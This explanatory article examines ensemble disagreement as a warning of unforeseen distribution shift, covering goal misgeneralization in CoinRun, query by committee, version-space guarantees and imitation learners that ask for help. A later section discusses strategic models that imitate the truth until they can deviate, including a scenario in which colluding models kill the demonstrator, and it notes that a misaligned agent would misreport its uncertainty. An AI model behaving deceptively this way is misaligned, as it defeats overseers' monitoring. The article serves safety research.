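# Ensemble disagreement at deployment as a warning of unforeseen distribution shift

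## What the method is and the problem it is meant to solve

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained for the same task and run on the same input. Engineers usually build ensembles for accuracy, since the members' average or majority answer tends to be better than a single model's. Disagreement among the members is also informative. If members that all fit the training data give different answers to a new input, the training data probably did not determine the correct answer. The system can then decline to act on that input, hand it to a person or ask someone for the correct label. A tripwire is a rule that triggers a cautious response like these when disagreement passes a set threshold.

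Warnings from ensemble disagreement matter most under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Developers can prepare for a shift they expect, for instance by collecting examples of it. They have no examples, labelled or unlabelled, of an unforeseen shift, and ensemble disagreement is appealing because it seems to need none. Whether disagreement still gives a warning in that situation depends largely on how the ensemble's members came to differ from one another.

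### Underspecification in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing agents that learn from rewards. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. The level ends if the character hits an obstacle or 1,000 time steps pass. Only the coin yields a reward.

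Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" coincided on every training level, so training gave no reason to prefer the intended rule. This is underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. Goal misgeneralization is the agent's competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

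A third rule, "reach the right-hand wall", would also have earned full reward in training. Langosco and colleagues separated it from "go right" by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through. But its critic, the component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the rest of the agent, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the component that chooses actions had learned different proxies for the coin from the same experience.

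A wrong rule of this kind can be hard to detect from results alone. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The agent was picking up coins that happened to lie on its way, yet it collected the coin in 59.13% of the shifted test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper gives better skill at avoiding monsters and lava as a plausible reason for the small gap.

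*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a model's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends partly on the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of rule that its design and training procedure favour, and partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. If chance decides, the several training runs behind an ensemble will produce both rules, and its members will disagree on inputs where the rules give different outputs, but if the inductive biases decide, every run will produce the same rule.

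### Diversify and disambiguate

One way to avoid this is to make the members differ on purpose. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates its method, DivDis, with a classifier for cows and camels. In the labelled pictures, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background therefore both classify the training data perfectly. They give different answers only on a picture such as a cow in the desert.

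Lee and colleagues define the set of rules at issue as F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }, where F is the class of rules the model can represent, L(f) is the expected error of rule f on the training distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. Any two rules in this set give nearly the same answers on data from the training distribution, so more such data, including the usual held-out validation set, cannot show which one is right.

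DivDis trains an ensemble whose members are output heads on one shared network, and it works in two stages. In the first stage, diversification, each head learns to predict the labels of the training pictures, while an added term in the training objective pushes the heads towards statistically independent answers on unlabelled target data, which are inputs from the expected deployment setting that come without correct answers. One head may end up classifying by animal and another by background. In the second stage, disambiguation, a person labels a few of the target pictures on which the heads differ most, and the developers keep the head that gets most of them right. For cows and camels, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between the animal head and the background head.

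The method requires foresight in choosing the target data. Lee and colleagues call the use of such data a "mild additional assumption", and it is mild in one respect, since nobody has to know in advance that the background is the misleading feature, or label the target pictures. But somebody does have to know where the system will work and collect inputs from there. The set F^ε is far too large to explore in every direction, and in their account the target data pick out the "directions of functional variation that are most important to us". The added term can use pictures of desert cows to push the heads to disagree, but only if the collection includes some, rather than just more cows on grass and camels on sand.

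Varying the training data is a simpler remedy, but it also requires developers to foresee the shift. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour on the shifted levels. A developer can do this only after considering that the coin might move.

### Keeping every member running

DivDis deploys only one of its heads. The alternative is to keep all the ensemble members running for as long as the system is in use, and to treat each new input as one that might differ from the training data, as a cow in a desert would. This requires a disagreement score, a threshold, and a decision about what to do when the score exceeds it.

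The simplest score is the vote split, which is the share of members outside the majority. If three of five members answer "cow" and two answer "camel", the score is 0.4. This score ignores how confident each member is. When members output numbers, such as the probability of a cow, another score is the sum of the absolute differences between their outputs, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of members i and j. Lee and colleagues use this sum to choose which target pictures to label.

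A further score comes from information theory. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, define disagreement as Σ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄), where pₘ is the probability distribution that member m gives over the possible answers, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Dividing the sum by the number of members M gives the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member. It equals H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ), where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a distribution: the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, less the average uncertainty of the individual members. (DivDis uses a different mutual information in training, between the outputs of two heads over a batch of inputs, and there a high value goes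 with agreement.)

To see what the subtraction achieves, suppose two members each give a picture a 50% probability of being "cow". The average is 50% and the mutual information is zero, because the members are unsure in the same way, as they might be about a blurred photograph. Now suppose one member gives "cow" 99% and the other gives it 1%. The average is still 50%, but the mutual information is about 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. The members have learned conflicting rules only in the second case, and a monitor that uses only the averaged probability cannot tell the two cases apart. This distinction is easy to miss in the literature. For example, when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues test falling back on a human, they threshold the averaged confidence and use the disagreement score only to inspect examples.

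To set the threshold, developers run the finished ensemble on held-out data from the training distribution and look at the scores of the inputs it handles correctly. With 10,000 such inputs and a tolerance of 1%, they set the threshold so that only 100 of them exceed it. This fixes the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary, correctly handled inputs on which the tripwire fires. The calculation uses no shifted data, so the method appears not to require foresight, but for the same reason it gives no estimate of how many errors the tripwire would catch after a shift. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues could plot accuracy against their confidence threshold on a mixture of familiar digits and unfamiliar letters because they already had the letters. Developers cannot plot that curve for an unforeseen shift because they have no data from it.

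When the score passes the threshold, a classifier can abstain (return no answer), pass the case to a person, or query a human or another trusted source for the correct answer or action. The reply to a query settles the case and also shows which members were wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this process with a drawing of four positive and four negative points on a plane, which four different boundaries all separate correctly. A new point falls on the positive side of some boundaries and the negative side of others, so the system asks a person for its label, and the reply changes which boundaries remain plausible. An agent halfway through a task may have no harmless way to stop, and people can be slow to respond. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda built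 around agents that ask for help, therefore wants the agent to do nothing or follow some safe fallback while it waits.

### What agreement can hide

Whether the members agree and whether the ensemble's combined answer is correct are separate matters, which leaves four cases.

| | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Members agree** | Ordinary operation, no alarm | Shared error, no alarm |
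| **Members disagree** | False alarm, at the cost of a person's time or a delay | Useful alarm |

The tripwire is useful in the bottom right cell and costs money in the bottom left. The dangerous cell is the top right, where all members give the same wrong answer. This shared error looks like ordinary operation because the disagreement scores are low, so the system acts and nobody reviews the case. Lowering the threshold does not help, because a threshold low enough to catch unanimous members would flag every case.

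Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which every digit is a wrong answer. The networks disagreed more on letters that looked unlike the training digits and agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1. An ensemble in CoinRun would fail in the same way if its members had all learned "go right" and ran past the coin together. Even if the members had learned different goals, their disagreement might appear late, because "reach the coin" and "go right" mostly call for the same movement until the character draws level with the coin.

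So far the warning has concerned a single input, and it arrives in time to stop the system from acting on that input. Disagreement can also warn about a batch. If the members differ on 2% of held-out inputs, they should disagree on about 20 of 1,000 new inputs. A count of 60 would be strong evidence that the data had changed, even though each disagreement on its own might look like an ordinary false alarm. The batch count is therefore more sensitive to a change that affects many inputs slightly. However, it comes after the system has answered most of the batch, and it does not identify which answers were wrong. It also misses rare events. One picture of a cow in a desert among a million ordinary pictures would not noticeably change the count, and only a score for that picture could detect it.

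### Where the idea comes from

Using disagreement to decide when to ask for a label is older than deep learning. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky used it to choose the examples from which a learner would gain most. They draw the committee's members at random from the version space, the set of all rules in a given class that fit the training data. They then query an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative.

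Seung and colleagues reason that any input divides the version space, of volume V, into rules that answer yes, with volume V⁺, and rules that answer no, with volume V⁻. The expected information from the true label is −(V⁺/V) log₂(V⁺/V) − (V⁻/V) log₂(V⁻/V), which reaches its maximum of one bit when the two volumes are equal. These volumes are usually impractical to compute, but an evenly divided committee is an easily obtained sign of an even split. They apply this to a game in which the learner must find a hidden number between 0 and 1 and is told only "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Random guesses land less and less often in the interval that could still contain the number, so progress slows. Guesses that split the committee shrink the interval by a constant proportion on average, so the error falls exponentially.

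The analysis assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and that the members are drawn at random from the version space. Its goal is faster learning, not shift detection. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) brought the committee closer to a monitor by using it to filter a random stream of inputs and pick out the informative ones for labelling.

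Deep ensembles extended the approach to modern neural networks, with a much looser idea of how to obtain the members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks, five by default, on the whole training set, each with its own random starting values and random data order. They also tried giving each network a different random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, but performance got worse. The members of the ensemble they recommend therefore differ only by chance. No step in the method deliberately spreads them over the version space, although they suggest decorrelating the members' predictions as future work.

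The proposal entered AI safety as "inductive ambiguity identification". Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) introduce it in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with a well-known parable about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training pictures, all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues argue that a better classifier would detect that the data contained no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask the user what to do about them. They discuss methods that keep a set of plausible hypotheses and consult a human when those hypotheses disagree.

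Taylor and colleagues note that such methods usually assume either a very simple class of hypotheses or test data from a distribution that was available during training. They consider both assumptions far too strong for general use. They also describe a case in which the Soviets learn of the classifier and start disguising their tanks, so the system causes its own distribution shift. They want more than good average performance because a single error could be very harmful in the applications they have in mind.

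### The hope and the doubt

The case for the method rests on the argument that developers cannot foresee every situation a system will meet. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and, once deployed, finds a vase there. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The developers could add vases to the training data, but they could not add every object, and situations will arise that did not exist at the time of training. Better generalization cannot recover an answer the data do not contain, and constant human supervision becomes impractical as the number of systems grows. Plaut concludes that the system itself should recognize when it is uncertain and ask.

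An ensemble looks well suited to the task because nobody has to list vases in advance. If the training data don't determine how to treat vases, then rules that treat them differently all fit the data, and an ensemble containing some of these rules will disagree when a vase appears. The ensemble doesn't need to contain every such rule, since one member that disagrees with the rest may be enough to bring in a person.

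The weak step is the assumption that at least one ensemble member has learned a rule that conflicts with the others. Underspecification guarantees that the version space contains conflicting rules, but five training runs may all find the same one. Langosco and colleagues report that the misdirected behaviour in their experiments was consistent across multiple random seeds, which suggests that in CoinRun the bias of the training process affected the learned rule more than chance did. Even if one member does learn a different rule, the alarm threshold can hide its disagreement. If one member in five disagrees with the rest on 3% of ordinary inputs and the developers tolerate false alarms on only 1%, a tripwire based on the vote split has to ignore cases where only one member disagrees. Plaut also reports that in tests on CoinRun, an ensemble trigger did no better than asking for help at random.

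Deliberate diversification trains the members of an ensemble to disagree on inputs that someone collected beforehand, so it again requires foresight. A defender can reply that it requires less than before. Suppose DivDis has used pictures of deserts to train one head to classify by the animal and another by the background. These heads might well also disagree on a cow in the snow, even though nobody collected pictures of snow. Only experiments can establish how far disagreement learned on one kind of input carries over to another.

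## When agreement provably guarantees a correct answer

Under certain conditions, agreement among rules that fit the training data guarantees that their answer is correct, even after a shift nobody foresaw. Suppose that a class of rules H contains a rule h* that gives the correct answer to every input, and that the training pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are labeled correctly, so yᵢ = h*(xᵢ) for every i. Then h* belongs to the version space V, the set of rules in H that reproduce all the training labels. If every rule in V gives the same answer to a new input x, that answer must be h*(x), which is correct.

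The proof holds for any input x, whether it comes from the training distribution, another country, or an adversary who has studied the system. Most guarantees in learning theory are weaker in this respect because they only bound the average error on new inputs from the training distribution. But the proof requires H to contain the correct rule, an assumption known as realizability. The labels must also be free of errors, because a single wrong label would remove h* from V, and the check must cover every rule in V rather than a sample of them. Finally, the proof assumes that the correct answer to a given input is fixed, so the guarantee does not hold if the standard of correctness changes after training.

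Suppose a vaccine store wants to automatically reject deliveries that arrive too warm. Its developers consider eight rules of the form "reject at k degrees or above", with k running from 1 to 8. All past deliveries measured either between 0 and 1 degree or between 9 and 15 degrees, so all eight rules fit the records. If a delivery arrives at 4 degrees, four rules reject it and four accept it, so the system asks an inspector. If another arrives at 30 degrees, it is hotter than anything in the records, but all eight rules reject it and the system can safely do the same. Training data can therefore determine the answer even for an input far from them.

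A third delivery arrives at −20 degrees. All eight rules accept it, although freezing has ruined the vaccine. The correct rule rejects anything outside a temperature range, and the developers' list contained no rule of that kind because nobody had thought about frost. To rely on the proof, developers therefore still have to foresee the form of the correct rule, though not the inputs. This can be much easier than foreseeing the inputs, but sometimes it is no easier.

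### How many questions the system has to ask

If the system asks for the correct answer whenever the rules in V disagree, it asks at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. Each answer contradicts at least one rule in V, and the system discards every rule that the answer contradicts. It never discards h*, so at least one rule always remains. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even if an adversary chooses them.

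With eight rules the limit is seven. Suppose the correct threshold is 8 degrees and deliveries arrive at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 degrees in that order. At 1 degree only the rule with k = 1 rejects, the inspector accepts, and one rule goes. The same happens at every step, so the store asks seven questions. A luckier order needs only three:

| Delivery | Rules that reject it | Rules that accept it | Inspector's answer | Rules left |
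|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | k = 1, 2, 3, 4 | k = 5, 6, 7, 8 | Accept | k = 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 6 degrees | k = 5, 6 | k = 7, 8 | Accept | k = 7, 8 |
| 7 degrees | k = 7 | k = 8 | Accept | k = 8 |

Query by Committee makes this faster progress by choosing its inputs, but a deployed monitor has to process inputs as they arrive, so its developers should plan for something closer to the worst case.

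Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, built a general framework for this kind of trade-off. At each step, the learner receives an input, possibly from an adversary, and either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know" and then observes the answer. It succeeds if, with high probability, every answer it gives is accurate and it outputs "I don't know" fewer times than a fixed limit. Discarding contradicted rules is one of the simplest algorithms that meet this standard for a finite class.

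A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can follow the majority of the remaining rules, and each mistake then removes at least half of those rules. With a million rules, it makes at most 19 mistakes. A learner that must never be wrong may instead need 999,999 queries for the same class.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied perfect selective classification, a version without queries. The system trains once, then answers only when all hypotheses in the version space agree. Under the conditions above it never makes an error, so only its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, remains to be measured.

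The query limit gives a simple bound on coverage for a finite class H. If n + 1 labelled inputs are drawn independently from one distribution and presented in sequence, the rules in the version space can disagree on at most |H| − 1 of them. The chance of disagreement never rises as more data arrive, so after n training examples the chance that the system refuses the next input is at most (|H| − 1)/(n + 1), averaged over possible training sets. For eight rules and 699 examples, this bound is 1%.

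The guarantee against errors still holds under distribution shift, since it applies to any input, but the estimate of coverage may not, because it assumes that new inputs resemble the old ones. If the vaccine store takes on a supplier whose deliveries all arrive at 4 degrees, the system may refuse all of them. Refusing is the right way for a tripwire to fail, as long as somebody is available to deal with the refusals.

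### The price of a rich class

The natural protection against an oversight like frost is to put more rules into H. But including every possible rule makes the method useless, because the system then abstains on every input that was not in the training data. For each rule in V that accepts such an input, V contains another that rejects it and is otherwise identical, so the rules in V never all agree.

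Much smaller classes can have the same problem. One example is the class of rules that draw a flat boundary through a space with d dimensions, one for each measured feature. Such boundaries can separate d + 1 points under any assignment of labels, unless a single flat boundary passes through all the points. With d training examples, two boundaries can therefore both fit the data and give a new input opposite labels. A system with 1,000 features and 1,000 training examples could not determine the label of any new input that meets this condition.

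One way to check for agreement is to add the new input to the training data with one label, refit the rule, and then repeat the exercise with the other label. The version space agrees only if one of these attempts fails. A neural network large enough to fit both versions has a version space that is divided on that input, whatever a few trained copies of it may answer. (Some tests apply a related idea to a whole batch of deployment inputs, with statistical guarantees for the batch.)

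A rich class can also require an enormous number of queries. Suppose exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible settings of a machine's 20 switches causes a fault, and the class contains one rule for each setting that might be the faulty one. Each query about a safe setting eliminates only the rule that labels it faulty, so the system may have to make 1,048,575 queries. A system that always answered "safe" would be wrong about just one setting. That system is clearly better if the fault blows a fuse, but the choice is much harder if the fault destroys the plant.

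### An imitator that weighs its candidates

Developers can give rules different weights to avoid treating every conceivable one as a serious candidate. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does this for a learner that tries to imitate a human demonstrator. The demonstrator's choices can be partly random, and the environment never restarts, so a mistake may be permanent. There is no separate deployment phase, and the learner can hand a decision to the demonstrator at any time and learn from the choice. This matters for unforeseen shift because the learner's own actions may take it into situations unlike any it has met.

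The learner starts with a finite or countable set of models of the demonstrator. Each model π has a prior weight w(π), and the weights sum to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that gave the chosen action a high probability gain weight. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developers choose.

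Suppose four models have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and α is 0.1. The third model stays because its weight is about 16% of 0.95, the combined weight of the top three. The fourth drops out because its weight is only 5% of the total. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the learner more cautious.

For each possible action, the learner then takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. Suppose the three remaining models give "brake" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and "continue" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The learner brakes with probability 0.7, continues with probability 0.1, and queries the demonstrator with the leftover probability of 0.2. If all three models had given each action 0.5, the lowest probabilities would sum to 1 and the learner would not query. Like the mutual-information score, this rule responds to conflict between models but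 not to uncertainty they share.

The safety argument extends the version-space proof to probabilities. As long as the top set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own, so the learner is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be to take it. Writing w for the prior weight of the true model, Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1 in 1,000, setting α to 1 in 100,000 makes that probability at least 99%.

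They also bound the queries. If θₜ is the probability of a query at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

A finite sum of cubes forces the query probability towards zero, but it doesn't limit the total number of queries. For example, a probability of 1/√t satisfies a bound of this kind but would still produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. The bound also grows quickly as w shrinks, at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w, because α must be smaller than w. The paper acknowledges this as a weakness.

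In a small simulation, the learner made far fewer queries than the theorem's bound allows. The demonstrator works for a travel agency with three fussy clients and chooses four features of each restaurant recommendation, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. Each model assigns a probability of one third, two thirds or one to every feature for every client, so there are 3¹² models, about half a million. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly do not match the right probabilities. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the learner made about 487 queries on average in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs, and no client left. If all models start with equal weight, the bound for this case is around 10⁵⁰. The result suggests that the method can need far fewer queries than the bound, but this was an easy case in which the true model was in the set by design.

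Another theorem limits how likely an event, such as a disaster, can be with the learner in charge if it would be very unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge. The theorem assumes that the true model stays in the top set and that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The limit falls much more slowly than the demonstrator's probability. In the long run, squaring an already tiny probability for the demonstrator lowers the learner's limit only about eightfold.

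The guarantee depends on the true model's prior weight, which must be positive and which developers must estimate to set α. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below this weight but cannot offer general guidance on estimating it. A period of pure demonstration beforehand can raise the weight, quickly if many rival models make wrong predictions during it and slowly if they go wrong one at a time. Cohen and colleagues also concede that any computational model will differ somewhat from a real person. They think a close approximation in the set would plausibly give similar protection, but they do not prove it.

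### Asking for help with unfamiliar inputs

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) obtain a guarantee without using an ensemble. Their agent asks for help when an input is too dissimilar from those it already knows about, regardless of how many rules agree on it. The result therefore supports asking for help after a shift, but it isn't evidence that ensemble disagreement is a good way to decide when to ask.

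At each step t, the agent observes an input xₜ and takes an action yₜ, which has a chance μ(xₜ, yₜ) of causing no catastrophe. The agent tries to maximize the product of these chances over all T steps. A product suits errors that nobody can repair because it reflects how small risks accumulate. For example, an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. Instead of acting alone, the agent can query a mentor and see what action the mentor's policy πᵐ would take.

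The measure of success is the regret,

R_T = E[ log Π μ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − log Π μ(xₜ, yₜ) ],

which compares the mentor's record with the agent's. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the regret and the rate of queries go to zero as T grows. The regret covers the whole run and is not an average per step, so the agent ends up nearly as safe as the mentor over the entire period. It doesn't end up safer, and a mentor who takes dangerous actions will pass the danger on.

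The central assumption is local generalization, which means that if the mentor's action is safe for one input, it is probably also safe for a similar input. This becomes less reliable as the inputs become less similar. The mentor's policy must also belong to a restricted class. The class can have a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner even when the correct policy is in the class. Alternatively, it can have a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way) if the adversary is "smooth", meaning that it cannot concentrate on a few hand-picked inputs. These are standard conditions for learning from a stream of data when mistakes do little harm. The theorem shows that a mentor and local generalization are enough to extend such learning to cases where mistakes can be catastrophic.

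Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut illustrates why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot tell which is which until it is too late.

In the vaccine store, similarity and agreement can lead an agent to ask about different deliveries. An agent that measures similarity by temperature would ask about the frozen delivery, which all eight rules got wrong, because −20 degrees is far from anything in its records. It would also ask about the delivery at 30 degrees, even though the rules already settled the answer. Similarity works only if the measure of distance reflects what matters. If the agent compared deliveries by the appearance of the box, a frozen one would look familiar.

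Plaut treats this as a limitation because the algorithm has to compute distances between situations perfectly, which he calls unrealistic. The framework also fails if no mentor is available. For that case, he describes a result with Liaw in which the agent can follow its trained policy or abstain without penalty. The agent explores cautiously outward from familiar situations and abstains in very unfamiliar ones. The proof assumes that the reward for acting does not drop suddenly as situations become less familiar, and that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

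### Members that agree until it suits them

The guarantees based on agreement must also hold if some candidate models are strategic. Such a model has a goal of its own and predicts the demonstrator correctly only so that the learner keeps it, waiting for a moment when a false prediction would serve that goal. Cohen offered the imitation learner as a way to limit what these models could achieve in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. The inner alignment problem is how to make sure that a trained system pursues the goal its training was meant to produce.

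His argument relies on the true model. Strategic models can agree with it for years, and the learner will have little reason to query while they do. When they finally give a high probability to an action the demonstrator would never take, the true model gives that action a probability of zero, so the lowest probability in the top set is also zero. The learner then queries the demonstrator, and the reply counts against every model that predicted something else. This works for any number of strategic models, as long as the true model is in the top set at that moment.

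Koen Holtman, a commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, tested this with a thought experiment. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ equally weighted models. One is true, and the rest are strategic, behaving perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted and then all predicting the same action, which kills the demonstrator. If α is 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models. The true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included, so the learner will almost certainly carry out the attack. If α is 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes every model, and the true one forces a query. Holtman concluded that the construction works when α is below one divided by the number of models, and that above this level the developers would need a prior that favours honest models.

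Evan Hubinger raised the possibility that strategic models might cooperate by imitating the true model until it fell out of the top set, then all deviating from it at once. michaelcohen replied that waiting would not help them. The true model can leave the set only if its weight falls below α. If the demonstrator really does act according to that model, the inverse of its weight does not rise on average, whatever the other models predict. The inverse starts at 1/w, so by a standard inequality the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. This is the theorem's bound, and it holds however well the strategic models coordinate.

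The number of queries required is a more serious problem. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a case with N equally likely models and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the wrong models propose the same disastrous action. On each of the others, only one wrong model proposes something other than the correct action. Since the decisions look alike, the learner's only safe option seems to be to query nearly every time. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a realistic model of a person.

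michaelcohen accepted that the dependence on 1/w is real in the worst case, and noted that his own bound is worse still. He considered the case far-fetched as a description of ordinary learning, however, because almost any real observation would rule out at least half of the wrong models. What remains after that is a contest between the true model and the competent strategic ones, and the number of queries depends on how much more prior weight the strategic ones have.

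The learning theorist Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for this contest, for the case of two possible actions and a demonstrator who never acts at random. Suppose strategic models have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true model has a weight of at least δ. The learner acts without asking if all remaining models agree, or if the models for one action outweigh those for the other by more than ε, a margin too large for the strategic models to have created. Otherwise it queries the demonstrator. At first each query removes about half of the remaining weight, and later each one removes at least one model, so the total number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 1% and δ is one in a million, the first phase takes about seven queries and the second up to around 10,000.

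Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for such a demonstrator, but he thought the ratio ε/δ could easily be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If the prior favours short programs, a strategic model that is 100 bits shorter than the honest one gets 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. michaelcohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, because a strategic model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program containing the truth as one part can still be shorter than the truth written out directly. Neither had a proof, and the practical value of the guarantee depends on which of them is right. Christiano also worried that many systems might stop and wait for human answers at the same moment.

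Hubinger argued that neural networks from the same training process are likely to behave very similarly, and that ordinary training finds one good model instead of keeping track of all the plausible ones. Vlad Mikulik asked what would happen if the approximation made all the top models err together. michaelcohen agreed that networks might have correlated errors and replied, "I only claim to solve the inner alignment problem in theory". Kosoy suggested approximating the top set with networks trained from different random starting values, but accepted that the formal guarantee would no longer hold.

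Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends asking for help to be part of training an agent to be aligned, which may continue after deployment, rather than a monitor to catch an agent that is already deceptive. An agent uncertain about its true objective has a reason to ask, because it can learn more about that objective from the reply.

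This answer fits a single agent that decides for itself when to ask. In an ensemble tripwire, however, a separate rule compares the members' outputs, and no member can cancel the alarm. A lone deceptive member gains nothing by hiding its uncertainty, because its false answer will conflict with the honest members' answers. The tripwire can fail when every member is deceptive in the same way, because they then give the same wrong answer.

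### What a handful of networks lacks

The version-space proof keeps every rule that fits the data because nobody can tell which one is correct, and keeping them all ensures that the correct one is included. Cohen and colleagues drop models with very little weight, which introduces a small, known probability of dropping the true one. Five trained networks are only five candidates from an immense version space, and training does not identify the others, so the networks provide neither complete coverage nor a known probability of missing the correct rule.

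For a single input, the requirement is a little weaker. If all members agree and at least one is right about that input, they are all right, even if no member is right about every input. Suppose each training run independently has a probability p of producing a member that handles a certain new kind of input correctly. The chance that all M members get it wrong is (1 − p)ᴹ. With five members, this is about 3% if p is 1/2 and 77% if p is 1/20. In the second case, it would take 90 members to bring the chance down to 1%. Developers cannot measure p for an unforeseen shift. If the training process always leads to the same wrong rule, p is zero and adding members does not help.

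The proofs also require a query whenever a single candidate dissents, and a threshold set to limit false alarms can rule that out.

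## Why models trained on the same data agree on inputs they have never seen

The spread of an ensemble's predictions measures how far the members are from one another, not how far they are from the truth. Suppose M members each predict a number. Let fᵢ be the prediction of member i, f̄ the mean of the predictions and y the truth. Then

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

The left side is the squared error of the mean prediction. On the right, the first term is the members' average squared error, and the second is the square of their spread, where spread is the standard deviation of their predictions.

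If the truth is 10 and three members predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, their mean is 5.0 and its squared error is 25. This equals the members' average squared error, about 25.007, minus their squared spread, about 0.007. The spread is about 0.08, while the error of the mean is 5. If the truth had been 5, the same predictions would have been almost perfect, but the spread would still have been about 0.08, because it is calculated from the predictions alone.

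A monitor that treats spread as a sign of error works if most of the error differs from member to member. Member i's prediction can be written as fᵢ = y + b + dᵢ, where y is the true value, b is a bias that the training process gives every model, and dᵢ is the member's own deviation, with mean zero and variance v across training runs. If the deviations are independent, the mean prediction of M members has expected squared error b² + v/M. Adding members shrinks v/M and improves the estimate of v, but it does not reduce b, and comparing the members' outputs cannot reveal b.

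A similar identity holds for classifiers, and *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the Brier score. This score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the classes are "cow" and "camel", the picture shows a cow, and two ensemble members give "cow" 90% and 50%. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged prediction of 70% scores 0.18, and the difference of 0.08 is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the two classes. If both members had given "camel" 99%, the variance would have been zero even though each member would have scored about 1.96, close to the worst possible score of 2.

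Developers can count shared errors once they have labels. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines "average wrong agreement" as the share of comparisons between two members in which both give the same wrong answer. Five members form 10 pairs, so three inputs give 30 comparisons, and 12 wrong agreements would give a score of 0.4. After an unforeseen shift, however, labels usually arrive after the system has acted, if at all.

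### Ten crash predictors with a common bias

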